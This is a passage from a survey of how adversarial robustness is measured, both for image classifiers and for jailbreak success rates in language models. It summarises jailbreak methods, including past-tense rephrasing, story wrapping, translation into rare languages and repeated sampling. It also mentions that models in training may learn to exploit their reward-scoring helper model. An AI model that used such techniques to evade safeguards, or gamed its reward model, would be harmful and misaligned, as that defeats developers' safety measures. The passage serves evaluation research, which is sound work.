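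A certificate guarantees that the model's label stays the same throughout the ball, whatever method the attacker uses, but not that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which would earn a certificate everywhere and be useless. Researchers avoid this problem on a benchmark by counting only correctly labelled images, but a deployed system doesn't know the correct labels. If an attacker has already altered an image, the system may certify the wrong label as stable under small changes. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attack tests where proofs are available, but they note that a proof covers only the images someone has checked.

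Any attacker who can make all the changes a perturbation ball allows can exploit an error found inside it. A certificate, which proves that the ball contains no errors, covers only attackers who can't make changes outside the ball. A certificate for an L∞ ball therefore gives no protection against a rotated picture.

### What counts as breaking a defence

Carlini and colleagues propose that attack papers should count a defence as refuted only if the attack stays within the defence's stated threat model. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attacker who finds errors with L∞ changes below 0.1, without keeping to the L2 limit, has learned something useful about how well the defence would work in practice but has not refuted that claim. Without such a rule, researchers could "break" any defence by choosing an attack it was never meant to stop, and nobody could tell which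 claims had been false.

By this standard, the repainted digits did not break the model from Mądry and colleagues. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and call the model's failure on those digits unsurprising. They object that a claim can hold under its own rules and still be worth little for security, and they doubt that further improvements under the standard rules would stop their background attack.

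Carlini and colleagues, like Gilmer and colleagues, want security papers to model a realistic attacker, and their checklist asks authors to justify any norm limit. They also want authors to test general image defences on rotations, shifts, common corruptions and increasingly strong noise. The two groups disagree less about the scope rule than about what to do when a paper states a narrow threat model but suggests in its introduction that the defence will protect self-driving cars. The scope rule doesn't penalise such a paper, since its formal claim may be true.

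### Errors that matter without an attacker

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing, only one of which is security. Another is that random tests are bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion runs, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. An attack searches for it directly. Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate on artificial test data was below one in 100 million.

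If the strongest possible attack finds no error inside the ball, no random disturbance inside it can cause one either. This is the inclusion argument again, with noise in place of the real attacker. But a successful attack shows only that at least one harmful change exists, and the chance of noise producing such a change could be one in ten or one in a trillion.

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) measured how well attack results reflect the errors caused by random noise. One experiment applied up to 700,000 random changes to each image and counted the image as a failure if any one of them fooled the model. Attacks of the same size still caused errors on far more images, and the two methods gave similar results only at large budgets.

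The main experiment used 2,000 ImageNet images and four ordinary pretrained networks. Rossolini first ran an attack on each image to find a harmful direction, then drew 256 random changes that leaned slightly in that direction and rescaled them to the size of the attack. A number κ sets how strongly the changes lean. They are pure noise at κ = 0 and come to resemble the attack as κ grows. The reference value for ImageNet was about 19, which is small compared with the noise's typical length of about 388 before rescaling. Many of these changes should cause errors if the attack has found a broad region of errors, but hardly any should if the region is very narrow.

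The results at an L∞ budget of 8/255 for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B, were:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Errors under leaning noise | Success on ViT-B | Errors under leaning noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 3.1% | 100.0% | 1.9% |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 70.1% | 8.1% |
| Rossolini's noise-based attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 87.8% | 8.2% |

PGD fooled both networks on almost every image, but random noise biased towards the perturbations it found seldom did. FGSM, which researchers consider a weak attack, found directions that were several times as harmful under noise. For a quarter of the random changes to cause errors on ResNet-50, Rossolini had to raise κ, which sets how strongly the noise is biased towards the attack's direction, to 165 for PGD, compared with 33 for FGSM. The images most at risk from nearly random noise were mostly ones that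 the network had classified with low confidence before the noise was added.

So a high attack success rate is a poor estimate of the risk from noise, and a stronger attack can give a worse estimate than a weaker one. The study doesn't undermine worst-case testing for people who need to know whether any error exists. It also doesn't show how adversarially trained networks would behave in the main experiment. Independent noise in every pixel is only a rough model of what goes wrong with real cameras.

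The third reason is scientific. A classifier can be more accurate than people on ordinary photographs yet do no better than random guessing after changes that would not confuse anyone. Carlini and colleagues take this to suggest that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, so robustness measures a kind of progress that clean accuracy does not measure. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini calls a classifier mistaking a cat for guacamole "not a real threat" but thinks it points to something fundamental about all machine-learning models.

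The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, since nobody can compute the gradients of a human brain, and some adversarial examples fool people who see them only briefly. But even without a precise comparison, a network that changes its answer when an image is altered invisibly must be relying on something other than what people see in the picture. Goodfellow argues, in a footnote to the paper with Gilmer and colleagues, that basic research on such failures may later be useful for security.

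A search can also find a model's errors when nobody intends it as an attack. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* gives the example of testing thousands of inputs to see which get the most clicks or earn the most money. If a model helps decide which inputs succeed, some of the winners will be ones it scored too high. The more inputs are tested, the more of these errors will be selected.

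Training AI systems can produce the same effect. Developers may use a helper model to score the answers of the main model during training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that many plans for making advanced AI safe depend on such helpers, and that the main model may learn to exploit them. Training rewards whatever raises the score, including answers that the helper wrongly rates as good.

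These are good reasons to care about errors that only a search would find. They are weaker reasons to confine the search to a norm ball. A company that tests thousands of finished advertisements never adjusts single pixels, and a language model in training can rewrite its whole answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that solving the small-perturbation problem would help with such wider ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and the others meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, but the best solutions simply trained models on the test's own measure and did not seem to carry over to other threats. (Later experiments have measured how far they carry over.)

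### Simpler goals for language models

Robustness research on language models has few of the advantages described above. An attacker can usually type anything, so there is no small set of changes to search or rule out. Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder than checking for a wrong label from a fixed list, because a person or another model has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and reasonable judges disagree. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

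Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should simplify some of their problems. They object to scores that combine different kinds of misbehaviour. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse such requests. A low score may reflect the developer's choices instead of weak resistance to attack. They propose tests with narrow goals, such as getting a model to use a slur, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. They also ask for fixed model versions, open models and shared leaderboards.

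Their most unusual proposal is a model that reveals a secret key only when the user enters a particular hidden input. The researchers who build it know that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to find it is inadequate. Image researchers have long had a similar check, because an attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with another and should always succeed. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues could not rely on this check for language models, because even unrestricted attacks needed a lot of human effort to work.

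Schwinn and colleagues take seriously the objection that simple tests could widen the gap between research and real threats. Real attackers have to get past input filters, output filters and monitoring as well as the model. People had also found that harmful requests put in the past tense got past most leading models, a weakness that automatic attacks had missed. They therefore offer the narrow tests as an addition to realistic ones. The hidden-key test mainly measures how well an attack searches, so a good score would be evidence about how well a model resists a determined person only if attacks that find keys also proved good at getting harmful answers.

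Rando and colleagues defend work on narrow problems by arguing that researchers who cannot solve them have "little hope" with the broader ones. The small-perturbation problem remains largely unsolved after more than a decade, so on this view the prospects for language models are poor. But a narrow problem is not always easier than the broad one. Rando and colleagues mention the opposing view that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler in one respect, because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whereas an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. Language-model developers can also check the finished answer for harmful content before the user sees it. An image classifier outputs only a label, such as "ostrich", which does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

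## The case for stating exactly what a robustness score estimates

Suppose a research team has a new jailbreak, a way of getting a language model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. It succeeds on 65% of the requests the team tries, while an older method succeeds on 40%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that figures like these often don't show that one method is better than another, or that one model is safer than another.

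Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate survival rates among everyone who might take the drug. The quantity that a figure estimates, here the survival rate in that wider population, is called an estimand. To call the new treatment better, doctors must also judge that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, given side effects and cost. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, enrolling more patients would not have made the comparison valid. The researchers find comparisons of this kind in well-cited work on jailbreaks.

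The argument for stating exactly what a robustness score estimates applies equally to people who want tests with realistic attackers and to people who want narrow, repeatable tests, since both report a score.

### From a goal to a number

Chouldechova and colleagues trace a reported rate back through four levels. The first is a broad concern, for example that people will use a chatbot to plan crimes. Researchers then turn the concern into a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

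- The success criteria, s, determine whether a given response to a given request counts as undesirable. One can picture an expert applying a company's written policy.
- The goal distribution, D, specifies which harmful requests attackers make and how often.
- The conditions, C, cover what attackers know, what they can change and what resources they have.

The third level is a protocol that a laboratory can run. A finite list of requests represents the goal distribution, D, and a judge, J, stands in for the success criteria. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model. Running the protocol produces the fourth level, the attack success rate. This is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked, so researchers also need an aggregation rule that combines several attempts at one goal into a single result. The threat model and the aggregation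 rule together define the estimand, α, which is the probability that the attack achieves a goal drawn from D.

On this account, two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that someone who knew both estimands exactly could draw the intended conclusion from comparing them. *Measurement validity* means that the reported rates measure those estimands accurately. A confidence interval guarantees neither, because it accounts only for sampling error. Running the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee them either. For example, if a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's questions, a second run of that benchmark no longer measures what the first run did.

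### The best of 392 responses

The clearest failure of coherence that they describe comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The reported success rates were 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation.

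For each request, GCG ran for 500 steps and then produced one response for the judge. Generation Exploitation used 49 settings and drew eight responses from each, which makes 392. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and the judge assessed that one. The first rate therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, and the second estimates, roughly, how often at least one response in 392 does. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is

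1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

A method that almost never works would therefore score about 0.01 under the first rule and 0.98 under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produced during optimization.

They then reran the experiment with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses at every setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature, which is the main control on randomness. The two results are compatible because a higher temperature spread the chances of success over more requests. If one request has a 40% chance per try and another has no chance, the average is 20%, and the best of 49 tries succeeds on one of the two. If both requests have a 20% chance, the average is the same, but the best of 49 almost certainly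 succeeds on both.

Elaborate jailbreaks should therefore have to beat simply repeating the request. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 methods about 50 tries per request, but gave the baseline, the unaltered request, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of them. In Chu's comparison, the best method had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable because they used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree in most cases. The high temperature is another reason for caution, since very random text may confuse a judge.

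Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of 50 harmful questions 100 times, without altering the wording, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted at least one success on every question. A language model following a written scoring guide counted successes on 25 questions, and one of the researchers, reading informally, counted about 21. Even the lowest count means that a model's first refusal is weak evidence that it will keep refusing.

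They also showed that changing the number of responses allowed can reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 responses, while an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32% with one response. With at most five responses each, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the runs.

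Counting the best of many tries is the right measure for an attacker who can keep asking, and counting a single try is right for a user whom the site will ban after one attempt. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of tries, which would serve readers who face either kind of attacker. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the best setting of an attack can fail on requests where other settings succeed, so a defender who blocks only the setting behind the headline figure may remain vulnerable to some of those requests.

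### When the judge is wrong

Suppose two rates do estimate comparable quantities. They can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. When each goal gets one response, the expected attack success rate is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Here α is the true success probability under the criteria s. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

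Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, both with α = 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each but makes different mistakes. On system A, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On system B, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge's error rates differ, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this.

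Judges do make such uneven mistakes. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed the best-scoring method in the comparison above, noticed that their judges often mistook a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Their rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while their language-model judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

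If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can undo the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a correction that dates from 1978, which in the notation above is

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. Researchers have to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, and they need separate estimates for each system to compare them fairly. The correction becomes unstable as TPR approaches FPR, because the denominator approaches zero. If the two are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about α.

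*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that an attack's reported success rate can partly reflect the judge's errors. Its researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, but by the paper's count, people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. The selection leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so it makes the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. But the flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in a reported rate. In one comparison, an attack that samples many slightly altered requests had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

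Repeated tries make a false success more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, 50 tries give a 39.5% chance of at least one false success. The largest gap they measured between the two judges was for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the refusal-phrase judge and 2.7% according to the language-model judge. When they examined 50 of the final responses, 31 had only translated the request back into English. Their tests cover three small models. Nobody had checked the language-model judge against human labels in this setting, so the 2.7% figure may be wrong too.

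### Harmful requests that are not harmful

A success rate can also be misleading because of the requests used to measure it. The 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered many of them without any jailbreak, with average success rates between 0.31 and 0.52 depending on the model, and as high as 0.94 in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, including one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

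They compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Only one answer would clearly have broken the policy, while seven cases were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material, and don't name a campaign or a candidate. Llama 3's response to one of the acceptable requests was only a request for more details. Chu and colleagues had concluded from success rates above 0.80 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable in this category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. If most of the requests do not clearly violate the ban, a high rate of answers is poor evidence for that conclusion.

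In test theory, this is a failure of content validity. It also makes comparisons between categories unreliable, since one category may contain much milder requests than another.

### The same scheme for an image score

The scheme carries over to small-perturbation tests with little alteration. For the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model, with its robust accuracy of 73.71%, it looks like this:

| Part of the scheme | In the image test |
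|---|---|
| Success criteria | The model returns any wrong label |
| Goal distribution | Photographs drawn at random from the same source as the test images |
| Conditions | White-box access and L∞ changes of up to 8/255 |
| Aggregation | An image counts as a failure if any attack in the sequence succeeds |
| Estimand | The share of such photographs that the model labels correctly under every allowed change |

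Writing out the estimand makes it easier to see where the positions on these tests disagree. Gilmer and colleagues object to the estimand itself, so their objection stands even if 73.71% is an accurate estimate of it. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, this is a conceptual gap, which a stronger attack program would not close. Measuring robustness to an attacker who is allowed to choose among several photographs, for example, requires a different estimand.

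Image tests avoid most of the problems that judges cause. As long as small changes never alter the correct label, the FPR is zero and the formula reduces to E(ASR) = TPR·α, where TPR is the share of vulnerable images on which the attack finds an error. The test can still miss vulnerable images, and the miss rate can differ between models. Suppose two models are each vulnerable on half of all images, and the attack finds 95% of the vulnerable images for one and 60% for the other. The reported robust accuracies will be 52.5% and 70%, although the models are equally robust.

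A robustness score also depends on which images are attacked. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes an audit in which researchers deliberately mislabeled a small number of training images that were already close to the boundary between two labels. After adversarial training, they searched for small changes that would make the model return the original label. With a budget of 8/255, they succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images for which the model had learned the wrong label. An ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the model had classified correctly. The 91.10% figure measures how easily an attack can reverse what the model learned about hand-picked images, not the share of ordinary photographs at risk.

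### An attack's own score as evidence

Some attacks aim to make a picture resemble a chosen target, and researchers may cite the attacked model's own score as proof of success. Yang and Zhou (2026) studied this practice in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, using CLIP and similar encoders, which convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its caption get a high similarity score. An attacker might alter a photograph of a dog until the encoder rates it as similar to the word "piano". The similarity score is bound to rise because the attack works by raising it.

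Yang and Zhou arrange the possible evidence as a ladder with five levels:

1. The attacker has chosen a target.
2. The attacked model rates the picture as closer to the target.
3. An independent model recognises the target.
4. The change affects a later system, such as one that writes captions.
5. People see the target.

Evidence at one level does not establish the next. To compare the second and third levels, Yang and Zhou attacked six encoders and showed the altered pictures to a separate image classifier. Four of the encoders had gone through adversarial training. The results for 300 attacks per encoder, at a very large L∞ budget of 64/255, were:

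| Encoder | Similarity to target, by its own score | Target among the classifier's top five labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP, ordinary training | 0.28 | 1.3% |
| FARE, adversarial training | 0.38 | 18.0% |
| TeCoA, adversarial training | 0.32 | 26.7% |
| PMG, adversarial training | 0.32 | 26.3% |
| TRADES, adversarial training | 0.32 | 21.3% |

Ordinary CLIP gave the highest similarity scores, but the classifier hardly ever recognised the target in its pictures. In a separate check, 100 steps of PGD raised CLIP's similarity score from 0.49 to 0.63 and slightly reduced the independent evidence for the target.

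Before testing all six encoders, Yang and Zhou predicted that those with higher similarity scores would produce less independent evidence. The prediction failed because SigLIP was low on both measures and the six encoders showed no consistent relation between the two. Within a single adversarially trained encoder, however, the pictures whose similarity rose most tended to be easier for the classifier to recognise, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51.

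They had also set a reference level in advance, using pictures blended half and half with a real image of the target. No encoder's average reached it, although the best came within 2.4%. When they repeated the calibration on other images, the level was low enough for the three best results to pass, so they left the matter undecided. The study covers one image collection and one type of attack objective, and no human viewers took part.

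The level an attacker needs depends on the goal. An attacker who wants to fool a search engine that ranks pictures by CLIP similarity needs only a high score from CLIP. The claim that a picture now contains a piano, in any sense another observer would recognise, requires evidence from a higher level.

### What benchmark builders report

Missing definitions are a common problem in AI testing generally. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of the defined concepts, such as "harmlessness", had no agreed definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. Most of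 the benchmarks also test abilities such as reasoning, not resistance to attack.

The review recommends defining the concept first, measuring its parts separately and checking whether unrelated skills affect the score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) explains how one might define something as abstract as reasoning. It uses Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a nomological network, which defines a concept by its expected relations to other things. For instance, good reasoning should correlate with good working memory but have little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers should set out these relations before they build the test, then check whether the scores follow them. If they don't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the test before the theory, because benchmark design is still immature.

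A similar network for language models might include the expectation that robustness is unrelated to response length. This is already in some doubt. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that attack success rates fall as models write longer responses, and they suspect that the judge's errors vary with length.

Freiesleben prefers this approach to Messick's because it better explains what the concept means. Messick's approach focuses on whether people are justified in the conclusions they draw from a score, which is often the more practical question for security. A company choosing a spam filter needs to know whether a higher score means less spam, but it can manage without a general theory of robustness.

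### Precise numbers and plain flaws

A precisely stated estimand can still be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an unsafe response as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise enough for a judge to apply without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. They note that even the usual definition, which counts refusing a harmful request as safe, is increasingly criticised.

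The goal distribution is harder to get right. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests people send to a deployed system would be a reasonable choice for comparing types of risk. A company could sample these from its records, but outside researchers usually can't. The records also reflect the defences in place at the time, and attackers may change their approach once a new defence appears. An estimand based on last year's attacks can therefore be precisely defined but no longer represent current attacks.

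Some tests are useful without estimating how often a system fails. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, can serve as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". One confirmed example shows that a flaw exists, however the testers found it, and may reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to measure. A single counterexample also refutes a certificate that a model makes no errors within a norm ball, but it doesn't refute a robust accuracy of 73.71%, which already allows for many failures. Researchers can also refute a claim that a language-model defence gives complete protection by defeating it with an attack tailored to it, without estimating how often real attackers would succeed.

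When a test finds no harmful answers, its value as evidence depends on how often safe and unsafe models give them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one test request in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. With 520 independent requests, the unsafe model has a 59% chance of a clean result and the acceptable one a 77% chance, so passing does little to tell them apart. If harmful answers were ten times as common in both, a clean result would be about 14 times as likely from the acceptable model. Even an attack that succeeds 90% of the time does not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones if it succeeds equally often against both.

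## Whether a small distance means the same content to a person

A small-perturbation test gives every picture within distance ε of an original the original's label. This is sound only if a person would give all those pictures the same label, and if ε is large enough, some of them show something different. The test is also incomplete, because many changes that preserve the content, such as a slight rotation, fall outside that distance. Both errors reduce the test's content validity.

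### A shift of one pixel

If a picture of 32 × 32 pixels has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1), moving the pattern one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person still sees the same stripes, but all 3,072 values (three per pixel) have changed by 1. The L∞ distance is therefore 1 and the L2 distance is √3,072 ≈ 55.4, both the largest possible. A plain grey picture, with every value at 0.5, has no stripes but is only half as far from the original by either norm.

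If the stripes are eight pixels wide, the shift changes only one column in eight and the L2 distance falls to 19.6. The L∞ distance is still 1, because shifting even one sharp edge between black and white switches some pixels from one to the other. Adding a small white sticker to a black surface also gives an L∞ distance of 1.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured how far a small rotation and shift moved photographs of a dog and a horse from their originals. Both animals were still easy to recognise, but each altered photograph was at least 0.87 from its original in L∞ and 15.8 in L2, roughly thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

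Classifiers often fail on images that have been rotated or shifted. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations of rotation (up to 30°) and shift (up to about a tenth of the picture's width) on each test image, and counted the image as a failure if any combination fooled the model. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Trying just ten random combinations per image lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20%. Because a shift can push part of an object out of the frame, they repeated the test with a black border that kept the whole picture in view, and accuracy still fell to about 7%.

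These networks date from 2017, and the weakness could be partly fixed. Engstrom and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 82% by training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a vote over several transformed copies of each test image. But a norm-ball test would not have revealed the weakness.

### Pictures inside the ball that show something else

These tests use a norm to decide which nearby pictures should keep a picture's label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) examined how well different norms do this for handwritten digits. Under each of L0, L2 and L1 (the sum of all the changes), some pairs of different digits were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. L∞ did better in this example. A 7 and a 9 that were the closest pair in L1 were 0.996 apart in L∞, almost the maximum.

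That is some reassurance about L∞, but the distance between two pictures in a collection doesn't tell us what somebody could draw in the space between them. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people, who chose the best of ten labels for each picture. Some saw the originals. Others saw pictures altered to fool only a model, and a third group saw pictures altered by about the same distance to fool people as well. The average accuracy of each group was:

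| Type and size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So a picture can be close to its original by any of the three norms and still look like something else. Most attacks aren't designed to produce such pictures, but the rules allow them. However, the budgets for photographs were large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's limit for CIFAR-10, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times its L∞ limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller changes.

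### When the label should change and does not

If some of the small changes allowed in a robustness test turn an image into a picture of something else, a model can raise its robust accuracy by wrongly keeping the original label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described *invariance-based* adversarial examples, in which a change to the input alters the label a person would give but not the model's output.

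Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. Its last layer contains the scores for the labels and many other numbers that play no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, yet the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet labels. An approximate version of the method worked on a standard network. They attribute this result to the usual training loss, which rewards a model for using enough evidence to predict the label but does nothing to make it use the rest.

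Some work on invariance-based adversarial examples sets no limit on the size of the change. An ordinary mistake can then count as such an example, because an attacker can replace an 8 with any other digit that the model mistakes for an 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore searched for these examples inside norm balls, which limit the size of the change.

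For a picture x, ε\* is the size of the smallest change that makes people label it differently. The test considers every picture within a budget ε of x. If ε is below ε\*, all of those pictures that people can label should get the same label as x. If ε is above ε\*, they include some picture x₂ that people label differently, and the test counts a model as robust on x only if it gives x₂ the same label as x, which is wrong. Lowering ε avoids this but excludes more changes that wouldn't affect how people label the picture. Since ε\* varies from picture to picture, no single budget suits every picture.

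Tramèr and colleagues tested whether small changes to images of handwritten digits could change which digit people saw. For each of 100 images, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for altering the original. They also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that limited how much each pixel could change. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an L∞ limit of 0.3, 21% of the program's alterations and 26% of those made by hand succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

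A model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4 gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but certified accuracy also assumes that every image within the budget deserves the original label, and that was false here.

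Training for more norm robustness made the problem worse. Among models adversarially trained at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Training at 0.2 was enough to make a model do worse than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more. Where people's labels had changed at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, while the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues never did. (That comparison rests on few images, because few alterations of that size succeeded.)

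A model can learn to ignore changes that matter and still do well on ordinary test images, because the collection contains only centred, upright digits and no intermediate images that the model would get wrong. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue in this collection that a digit is an 8, and the clue survives an L∞ change of 0.4. A model can score well under attack by relying on that number, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, but models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

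### People's accuracy at the standard budget

An L∞ budget of 0.4 is about thirteen times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the results on digits might not apply to photographs. The best evidence at the usual budget comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the highest-ranked model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that it got wrong under AutoAttack.

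Three members of the team labelled the attacked images and then the originals. They averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images, 25% below their accuracy on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached a similar figure by another route. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

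L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. Extrapolated to unlimited size and perfect training images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. The agreement is striking, but the extrapolation is very long: by the paper's estimate, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for its best model.

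Three people and GPT-4 labelled attacked images, and 727 of the images were classed as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if any two of the four raters got it right. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect changed the object into a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This increase of nearly six points is about twice the improvement that had put the model at the top of the leaderboard.

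The figure of 727 could be too high or too low. The raters belonged to the research team, and some of the pictures may have been hard to recognise before the attack, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny. On the other hand, nobody checked the balls around the 7,371 images that the model got right. Those balls may also contain pictures of something else, which the model would label wrongly but the test would count as successes. The 90% figure does not measure how well people resist attack, because the attack was aimed at the model.

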